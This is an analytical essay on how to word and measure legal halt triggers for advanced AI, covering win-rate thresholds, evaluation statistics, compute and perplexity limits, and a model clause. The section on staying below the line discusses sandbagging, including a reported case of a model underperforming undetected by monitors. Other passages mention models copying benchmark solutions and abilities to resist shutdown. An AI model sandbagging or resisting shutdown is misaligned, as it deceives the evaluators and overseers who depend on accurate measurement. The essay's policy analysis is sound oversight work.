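| Wording | Possible reading | Wins needed of 9 | Of 20 | Of 100 |
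| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "most" | more than 50% | 5 | 11 | 51 |
| "a broad range" | no fixed share | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| "virtually all" | at least 90% | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| "essentially all" | at least 95% | 9 | 19 | 95 |

On System X's list, eight wins out of nine is 89%, so both of the stricter phrases would require all nine. "Essentially" presumably allows for exceptions, but a 95% cut-off allows one only if the list has at least 20 domains. "A broad range" depends on variety as well as number. Wins in mathematics, sales, law and nursing might be enough, but wins in five branches of mathematics would not.

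Trade law has an example of how judges handle such phrases. Countries may form a customs union if they remove barriers to "substantially all the trade" between them. In a 1999 dispute over Turkey's limits on Indian textiles, the WTO's Appellate Body noted that member countries had never agreed what "substantially" meant. It said only that the phrase meant less than all the trade and considerably more than some of it. It didn't have to decide whether Turkey met that standard, because the lower panel had assumed that it did.

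Countries later discussed a numerical benchmark. One proposal would have required them to end duties on 95% of tariff lines, the categories of goods in a customs schedule, and to pass a separate test of trade volume. This resembles counting domains and also weighting them by value. The AI definitions don't use the words "substantially all", but the ruling suggests that a court could rule out the extremes without giving developers an exact number.

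### Margin, reliability and breadth

An examiner needs two more cut-offs to decide whether a system is better within a single domain. The margin, m, is how much better its work has to be, and the reliability, r, is how often it has to be that much better. Breadth, k, is the number of domains in which it must succeed. With S_d and H_d as the quality of the system's and the human's work in domain d, the system meets the trigger if

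P(S_d − H_d > m) > r, for at least k of the n domains

The base case for System X has m = 0, r = 50% and k = 5. "Significantly outperform" and "greatly exceed" are about the margin, while "most" and "virtually all" are about breadth. None of the definitions compared at the start gives a figure for reliability.

A system might draft nine out of ten contracts slightly better than a lawyer but leave a ruinous gap in the tenth. It would win 90% of comparisons, yet a client could sensibly prefer the lawyer. For cyber attacks, where one success can be enough, a system that usually does slightly worse than a human but occasionally does far better is more worrying.

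Changing only the required win rate changes the verdict on System X.

| Win rate required in a domain | Domains won | Most domains? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50% | 6 of 9 | yes |
| At least 70% | 5 of 9 | yes |
| At least 75% | 4 of 9 | no |
| At least 90% | 2 of 9 | no |

### What forty comparisons can establish

System X's win rates have so far been exact, but a real examiner would estimate them from a limited number of comparisons. Suppose that there are 40 in each domain. System X's 65% in law and finance then comes from 26 wins. The usual 95% interval for a win rate w from N comparisons is

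w ± 1.96 × √[ w(1 − w) / N ]

which gives 50.2% to 79.8%. If one repeated the test many times, intervals calculated this way should contain the true win rate about 95% of the time.

When tests are small, the usual 95% confidence intervals contain a system's true success rate less than 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed this in *Position* with simulated tests whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula also fails for success rates near 0% or 100%. For example, it would give a system that won all 40 comparisons an interval of exactly 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects for small samples, or a Bayesian method.

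For System X's 26 wins, the Wilson interval is 49.5% to 77.9%. Whether the examiner can exclude 50% therefore depends on the formula, so a law that relies on intervals should name one. More comparisons would make this choice less important, but narrowing the interval to about five points either side takes roughly 350 comparisons per domain. If each used a seven-hour task like those in GDPval, the nine domains would require about 22,000 hours of professional work.

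The overall verdict is safer than the result in law and finance. System X has six wins and needs five, so the verdict would change only if at least two of them were mistaken. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues describe treats every true win rate as equally likely before the test. It gives a 3.0% chance that System X is no better than the median professional in law and finance, and a 0.6% chance in scientific research, its next narrowest win. If the errors are independent, the chance that both wins are mistaken is less than one in 5,000.

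### Correlated errors and repeated tests

Errors in different domains often have a common cause. The same graders might prefer an AI's polished prose, or the examiner might have recruited weak professionals throughout. Suppose that each of System X's two closest wins has a 10% chance of being wrong for reasons like these. If e is that chance and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the chance that both are wrong is

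e² + ρe(1 − e)

That probability is 1% if the errors are independent, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5 and 10% if they always occur together. More comparisons with the same graders wouldn't help. If the graders' taste added 20 points to every win rate, System X would really win only four domains, but thousands of comparisons would still give the inflated win rates, only more precisely.

Comparisons within a domain can also be less informative than they look. Suppose that the 40 in law and finance consist of five questions on each of eight contracts. A system that misreads a contract may get all five of its questions wrong. With c questions per contract and a correlation of κ between them, the 40 comparisons are worth only

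N / [ 1 + (c − 1)κ ]

independent ones. With κ at 0.5 that is about 13, and the interval widens to roughly 39% to 91%. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, reports that error bars calculated properly for such clusters can be more than three times as wide as the usual ones. The same model can also differ from itself between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

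This randomness gives a developer a reason to test repeatedly. If System X's true win rate in law and finance is 65%, one test of 40 comparisons has a 3.6% chance of showing 50% or less. A developer that ran 20 such tests and submitted only the lowest result would have a 52% chance of appearing not to beat the professional. A campaigner could likewise submit only the highest result. Repeated testing can also cause false alarms without any cheating. If any single positive test triggers a halt, each additional test of a system near the cut-off makes a halt more likely.

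The remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and count them all. Pooling the 20 tests would give 800 comparisons and an interval of about three percentage points either side of 65%.

### Flaws in the tests

Statistical intervals are also reliable only if the questions are sound. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

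SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether models can add features to real software, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it in February as a replacement for an older test that had become "increasingly contaminated". OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated process with a final human check found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers found 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

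Only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged got this closer look, so the audit could have missed flaws in the other 445. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set that classed 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable. That figure is compatible with OpenAI's, because a task can be solvable and still broken.

Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct programs, while tests that check too little raise scores by accepting unfinished ones. The best models reached 80.3%, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Weak checks could explain some of those passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from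 the projects' change histories.

Suppose 30% of System X's comparisons in law and finance are broken. Its true win rate, meaning its rate on the sound comparisons, then depends on which side the broken ones favour.

| Share of broken comparisons System X wins | Win rate on sound comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| None | 93% |
| Half | 71% |
| All | 50% |

Random flaws pull a result towards 50% but don't, on average, push it past that point. If the flaws all favour System X, correcting for them would remove its lead here, but the same correction would still leave it with 57% in scientific research. It would therefore keep five domains and meet the trigger.

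Contamination, when a model has seen test questions or answers in training, makes the model look better than it is. Under-elicitation makes it look worse, because an examiner who writes poor instructions, sets a small budget or uses an unsuitable harness may never see what the system can do. Saturation occurs when the system and the professionals all score close to full marks. The test then can't show who is better or by how much, which matters most for wordings such as "greatly exceed".

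Burnell and colleagues recommend private questions and an independent audit of the tasks and results. They list three sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, whether a test measures the intended ability, and the randomness of AI systems. The intervals calculated above reflect only randomness. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to measure cognitive abilities reliably, and they identify social cognition as one of the large gaps. System X's low score in managing and caring for people is therefore one of the hardest to check.

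### Staying just below the line

A count gives developers an incentive to keep one domain slightly below 50%. A system with exactly five wins out of nine avoids the trigger by losing any one of them, and its developer can choose the least profitable. System X would have to lose two. A developer might stop training on scientific research, remove an existing ability, or make little effort to score well on the official test.

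Whether this matters depends on the missing ability. A system that truly can't plan over months may be safer, so the trigger would have done some good, but a system that avoids a halt because it is bad at interior design is no safer as a result. If the developer could restore the missing ability in a week, the Ban Act's clause on easy modification ought to cover the system anyway.

The system may also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra could sometimes do this without monitoring systems detecting it, according to ynet's launch report, *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. A low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, because a system can score badly for many reasons but has few ways to score well on sound, private questions without the ability. Examiners should check results just below the cut-off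 most carefully, especially in domains where the system does well at closely related work.

### Stopping too early or too late

How much doubt a trigger should allow depends on how much harm would come from halting too early or too late. Halting too early delays new medicines and other benefits, and may help a rival country that doesn't halt. A false alarm could also persuade a legislature to repeal the law. If the halt comes too late, a system may already have caused a catastrophe, or somebody may have made copies that can't be recovered. One reason to consider a late halt worse is that people can usually resume development after an unnecessary one, though a long halt could be hard to end politically.

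Let q be the probability that the system really meets the standard, C_E the cost of halting a system that doesn't, and C_L the cost of failing to halt one that does. Halting has the lower expected cost when

q > C_E / (C_E + C_L)

The government should halt development once q passes 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, or 10% if a late halt is nine times as bad as the other mistake. People who disagree about the right cut-off may agree about a system's abilities and differ only over how much worse a late halt is.

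The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or unclear. In the textile case, the WTO required Turkey to prove its defence because Turkey was relying on an exception. A legislature could similarly forbid advanced development by default and make the developer show that its system falls short of the trigger. The developer has better access to the system, and under this rule it would gain nothing by withholding evidence.

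Criminal penalties need a different standard of proof from the halt. American prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the same standard governed the halt, the government would have to wait until it was almost certain. A law could instead allow a temporary halt on weaker evidence and require much stronger evidence for prison.

Applying different levels of certainty to each domain shows how much the choice of level affects the result for System X. The calculation again uses 40 comparisons per domain and the Bayesian method.

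| Certainty required that the system is better | Domains counted as wins | Most domains? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 of 9 | yes |
| 50% | 6 of 9 | yes |
| 95% | 6 of 9 | yes |
| 99% | 5 of 9 | yes |
| 99.9% | 4 of 9 | no |

The 10% standard adds visual design, where System X won 16 of 40 comparisons and has an 11% chance of actually being better. The 99.9% standard removes law and research. But requiring 99.9% certainty in each domain is much stricter than requiring it for the final verdict. If the errors are independent, the probability that System X beats the professional in at least five domains is about 99.98%. A law should specify whether its standard applies to each domain or to the final verdict.

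### The next model

A test result describes the system tested, and its developer may already be training a stronger one. On the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month. The benchmark's broken tasks make the exact rate doubtful, but if an assessment took six months, its result could clearly be out of date by the time it was finished.

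A safety margin can allow for this. If win rates rise by g points a month, and L months pass between the start of testing and the moment a halt takes effect, the examiner should use a line of

50 − gL

instead of 50. Suppose that System X's successors gain three points a month and the process takes four months. The line becomes 38%, so design, at 40%, counts as a win and System X has seven domains. With a delay of seven months the line is 29%, which adds managing and caring for people.

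The law itself has to include such a margin, because a court is unlikely to accept that a system with 40% "exceeds" a human. The margin will also sometimes halt systems whose progress would have stalled. Where possible, it is better to shorten the delay. An examiner can do this by gathering the human results before a new system arrives and reusing them, as long as the questions stay secret.

### Who decides

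Somebody has to set these numbers and rule on disputed results. OpenAI and one of its main investors, Microsoft, once planned to have a panel do part of this. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces their arrangement back to 2019, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2024 The Information reported that the private contract defined AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, which differed from the test in OpenAI's charter.

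Under terms announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a declaration. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would need.

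The arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which the payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, and later comments by OpenAI's Greg Brockman support him. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman said at Astra's launch in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. The two companies could replace a test of ability with a date because they were dividing money, but a legislature that wants to prevent a catastrophe can't know the right date in advance.

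Under a halt law, the panel would also need the power to start an investigation itself. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the panel's task was to stop it from doing so too soon. A developer facing a halt would gain by never declaring anything, so a panel that could act only after a declaration might never meet.

No such body had to rule on Astra. Brockman said the model qualified as AGI, but *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American review he cited is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. Under the Ban Act, as Sanders and Casar summarize it, an expert board would advise the new agency that enforces the ban, but their summary gives the board no power to decide. Elected politicians could hold an agency to account more easily than a panel, but they could also pressure the agency over a borderline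 case.

Adding experts doesn't necessarily make the verdict more reliable. If five experts each have an independent 80% chance of being right, their majority is right 94% of the time, but the majority may do no better than one of them if all five rely on the same broken benchmark.

Experts also need access to the system. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess alignment and safeguards rather than to compare its models with people. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access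 that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised. Such access would help a panel find out whether a low score was genuine, but at the pace seen on SWE-bench Pro, scores could rise by 28 points in four months.

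## Wording a halt trigger for uneven systems

An examiner applying the phrase "better than humans across most domains" must make seven choices, and nearly all of them can change the verdict on System X. A legislature could settle those choices in the law or replace the phrase with a test that doesn't require them. Any replacement should cover dangerous systems even if their abilities are uneven, let outsiders check the result, and take effect before harm occurs.

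### Limits on training compute

A limit on computation requires no list of domains or human baseline. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as part of a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* adds a stricter limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

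Outsiders could check these limits because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. A similar treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the top speed of 16 such chips at 1.584 × 10^16 operations a second. To reach the prohibited level, they would need

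10^24 / (1.584 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or two years without a break, and four years at a more realistic half speed. A run of 10^22 operations would take them only one or two weeks. A developer with a small hidden cluster could therefore avoid the monitoring fairly easily, but would struggle to break the ban.

The limit applies regardless of a system's strengths and weaknesses, so it would also stop harmless systems. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, used about four and five times the permitted amount of training. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up some benefits of AI. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high is much worse than setting it too low. The treaty's technical body could still authorise specialised training runs, such as those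 for medical purposes.

Efficient systems are a harder problem because, as algorithms and data improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, a training run at the limit would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months (ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.26 years). The draft would therefore also restrict research, including work on training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Somebody would have to decide which methods do that, so the agreement still requires some judgements about ability.

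The limits also don't cover improvements that involve no training. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, so if System X already existed, its owner could add the memory tool without any further training.

### Definitions by outcome

A law could instead define superintelligence by what it could do to people. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the Ban Act includes the domain test but also covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or "undermining" the US government. The treaty on If Anyone Builds It sets a higher bar. It defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is superhuman enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

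This trigger handles an uneven profile well in principle. A system that is very bad at nursing can still qualify if its other abilities are enough, while beating professionals at nine harmless jobs would not make a system qualify. But since nobody can safely run the test, the evidence would have to be indirect, such as simulation results or expert estimates. Whether a system qualifies could also change from one year to the next as governments secured their networks.

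The Act's wording also leaves gaps. A system that designs a biological weapon for a terrorist group doesn't "execute" anything by itself, so a developer could argue that it falls outside the definition. In the summary, the clause on easy modification is attached to the domain test and not to this one. On the other hand, "undermining" a government could cover a system that merely writes effective propaganda, which is far from disempowering humanity.

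Under the book's treaty, a developer who exceeds the limits on computation without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, so no one has to prove that superintelligence would result. The definition of superintelligence states what the treaty is meant to prevent, but inspectors can identify violations by checking whether developers have stayed within the limits. A national law could work the same way, although a criminal court might object to presuming a defendant's intent.

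### Limits on named abilities

Uneven systems are best covered by separate limits for cyber attacks, biological weapons and other named abilities, because the July attack on Hugging Face showed that a system can do harm while making basic mistakes elsewhere. An examiner can test each ability directly, and a system that exceeds one limit triggers the halt even if it is bad at something unrelated.

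The Ban Act contains part of this approach. Its new agency would monitor leading systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyber attacks. Removing an ability allows the rest of the system to stay in use, which is attractive when a system has one dangerous ability and many harmless uses. Removal works only if users can't restore the ability with a little training or a new harness, and the agency could not undo later modifications to a model that anyone can download.

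Timing is a weakness because a test can't find an ability until it exists. A lower warning level helps if the ability improves gradually, but much less if a single training run takes a model from below that level to above the limit. The list can also omit the ability that turns out to matter, which is one reason OpenAI has proposed a more general measure.

### Perplexity as a single measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would commit to staying within a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. OpenAI later called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations.

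Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. At each point, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_i)

and the perplexity is e^L. Lower is better for both. The quantity e^(−L) is easier to interpret, since it is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the scores in this table. The percentages assume natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

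| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An internal model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | unknown |

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. A limit therefore can't be set at the point where a system overtakes people in most domains. Perplexity involves no comparison with people, which is awkward for OpenAI's own plan, whose first principle is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes *relative to people*.

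In an uneven system, a single average can hide a peak. If v_j is the share of the test text that comes from domain j, and L_j is the model's log-perplexity on that part, then

L = Σ v_j L_j

This is another weighted arithmetic mean, with weights set by the choice of text. Suppose biology makes up 5% of the text and a developer improves a model's score on it from 1.0 to 0.6. The overall score falls by only 0.02, a quarter of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI measured its published scores on its internal code, which presumably contains very little biology.

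Perplexity also doesn't reflect most of what happens after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, including GPT-5, which more than doubled GPT-4's average on the ten-domain test.

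In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would allow. He fitted Epoch AI's capability index to log-perplexity and release date for 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

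If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially if companies respond to a limit by putting more effort into later stages of training. He adds that halving the speed may still be better than doing nothing. But slowing development by half would be a serious failure for a law meant to stop it.

Some of the other objections have partial answers. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, rejects the measure partly because scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Ivanov adjusted for this in his comparison. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. He also published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. This score is directly comparable with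 OpenAI's because the two companies use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text. To make similar comparisons, other companies would need a common text that nobody had trained on.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that scores on code exaggerate recent progress because newer models train on more code. Ivanov got almost the same main result from code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture. But scores on individual datasets agreed less consistently, and all his models were general-purpose, so the result doesn't show that perplexity would detect a model specialized in biology.

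A developer could also make a model look less capable than it is. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

O'Shei's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show what it will do once it has access to other systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related reservation from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities, according to thezvi, but has not named a concrete alternative measure.

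Perplexity still has two advantages as a warning sign. Developers can measure it during pretraining, before they have taught the model to use tools or reason at length. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computation doesn't account for. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, calls it a natural measure to base limits on. But OpenAI hasn't proposed a first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the milestone, how it would be measured and who would verify it are also unspecified. OpenAI's later statement, which People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* attributes to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, does say that the conditions for passing the first limit should concern how well people can monitor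 the model.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre wants to prevent this combination while allowing "Tool AI", powerful systems that lack at least one of the three and that people can control.

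His definition works like a weakest-link rule across three broad properties instead of nine domains. System X is strong on intelligence and fairly strong on generality, but its 20% in long projects suggests low autonomy, so it would probably count as a tool. The memory tool could change that without further training.

Autonomy can also rise quickly. Aguirre notes that a system must be 97% reliable at each step to complete a 20-step task about half the time. At 99%, it would complete the task 82% of the time, and its success rate on a 100-step task would rise from 5% to 37%. In March 2025 he estimated a 95% chance that present or already known techniques would bring planning to human level. A law that relied on systems remaining poor at planning might therefore not restrain them for long.

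A system that attacks computer networks by itself but can do little else also falls outside the combination, because it lacks generality. Aguirre proposes lighter rules for such specialised systems, along with firm limits on the computation used to train and run AI. For systems with all three properties, he proposes strict liability, under which a developer must pay for harm even if the developer wasn't careless. This gives developers a reason to leave out one of the properties. But a court can award damages only after the harm occurs, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

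None of the three properties has an agreed scale, so an examiner would still have to choose tests and a human baseline. The definition is more useful for deciding which systems need the strictest oversight than for deciding exactly when to stop.

### Two uneven systems under each trigger

Suppose System X took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and a second hypothetical system, a hacking specialist, took 5 × 10^23. The specialist wins 99% of comparisons in software and security but only 20% in each of the other eight domains. It can also break into well-protected networks without human help.

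| Trigger | System X | Hacking specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than the median professional in most domains | yes | no |
| More than 10^24 training operations | yes | no, but monitored |
| Able to disempower humanity | no usable test | no usable test |
| Any one named dangerous ability | depends on the tests | yes |
| Limit on perplexity | depends on the limit | depends on the limit and the text |
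| High autonomy, generality and intelligence | probably only with the memory tool | no |

Only the limits on named abilities clearly cover the specialist. They might miss System X, because its win rates don't show which networks it could break into. A legislature wanting to cover both systems would need a broad test as well as those limits.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no legislature has considered it. It settles all seven choices and uses the amount of training only to decide which systems the agency must test. Other numbers would be defensible.

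1. The agency tests every system trained with more than 10^23 operations for the abilities in paragraph 6. It also puts systems trained with more than 10^25 operations through the comparison in paragraphs 2 to 5. Testing begins when pretraining ends, and the agency repeats it every three months while development continues.
2. The comparison covers mathematics, software and security, scientific research, writing and translation, law and finance, persuasion and sales, visual and spatial design, running projects that last months, and managing and caring for people. It excludes control of a body or robot.
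3. In each domain, the agency compares the system with professionals in the middle fifth of their field, who have the same tools. It uses at least 350 tasks that the developer has not seen.
4. The system includes its tools and any one modification, the same for every domain, that costs up to $5 million and takes up to 30 days. On each task, the system may spend up to 25 times the professional's fee and take as long as the professional.
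5. All domains count equally. A system meets the general test if it wins more than 50% of comparisons in at least five domains and at least 25% in at least eight.
6. A system also triggers a halt if, with the tools and modifications in paragraph 4, it can do any one of the following:
   - break into well-protected critical networks without human help;
   - enable people without specialist training to make a weapon capable of mass killing;
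   - carry out AI research without human direction as well as a leading company's staff;
   - prevent its operators from shutting it down.
7. The agency orders a halt if there is at least a 10% chance that the system meets paragraph 5 or 6. The halt ends if the developer shows that the chance is lower. Criminal penalties require proof beyond reasonable doubt.
8. An independent panel reviews every list and number within two years and every two years after that. The existing rules stay in force until the legislature replaces them.

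The floor in paragraph 5 excludes systems that barely beat humans in five domains and are useless in the other four. The clause allows one exception so that a single weakness can't exempt an otherwise superhuman system from the halt.

With its memory and image tools, System X wins eight domains and its lowest win rate is 30%, so it triggers a halt. It also triggers a halt without the tools, because it wins six domains and only its win rate on long projects is below the 25% floor. But if the tools weren't counted, its developer could avoid the halt by reducing its win rate in managing and caring for people from 30% to 24%, which would put a second domain below the floor. Counting the memory tool prevents this, because the win rate on long projects is then 55%. The spending rule covers the 20 professional fees that System X needs for its best results in research. If prices fell fivefold each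 year, work that costs 25 fees today would cost one fee in two years, about when the panel next reviews the limit.

The hacking specialist does not meet the general test because it is better than humans in only one of the nine domains, but its ability to break into networks is enough to trigger a halt. The agency would have to test the system because training it took more than 10^23 operations. A medical model trained with 10^25 operations that had none of the named abilities would remain legal, whereas MIRI's limit would prohibit it unless the technical body authorised it.

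The clause would sometimes halt systems that weren't dangerous. A system slightly better than median professionals at writing, law, design, mathematics and management would meet the general test if its other results were at least 25%, even if it couldn't attack anything. Using the 99th percentile of professionals as the baseline would reduce such mistakes, but using the median leaves more time to act before a system outperforms the people in charge of it.

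### Keeping precise lists up to date

One objection to a detailed clause is that it will be out of date within a few years. Pachocki points out that GPT-4 had largely mastered the tests researchers once used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the next important abilities may be ones nobody is testing for. A list written today could miss those abilities, while a judge could interpret "most domains" broadly enough to include them.

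Anyone applying the phrase "better than humans across most domains" needs a list of domains. If the trigger doesn't include one, the examiner has to draw it up after seeing the system, when everyone involved knows which version would produce the verdict they want. A list written two years earlier may be wrong in places, but nobody chose it to fit that system.

A law can also be easier to update than an ordinary statute. MIRI's draft agreement would let a technical body revise definitions and limits, and test new models to see whether those limits still make sense. The body's director could make emergency changes for up to 30 days, after which they would need approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Because the council acts unanimously, either country could let an emergency restriction lapse by refusing to approve it. It would be safer to keep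 a new restriction in force unless both countries voted to remove it.

The draft also requires a review conference every three years. That seems too slow, given that the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. The two-year interval in the illustrative clause might be too long too, so certain events should trigger an earlier review. For example, if a new model's perplexity fell well below the previous best, the panel could start looking for new dangerous abilities before the developer released the model. The panel wouldn't use perplexity to decide whether to halt the model, so the gaps in what it measures would do less harm.

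If an agency can add abilities to the list quickly, a system that a developer spent $500 million training could suddenly become illegal. The agency could also use this power against a company whose owner had criticised the government. A legislature could limit the power by letting the agency add an ability for 90 days on its own authority and requiring a public vote to keep it on the list.
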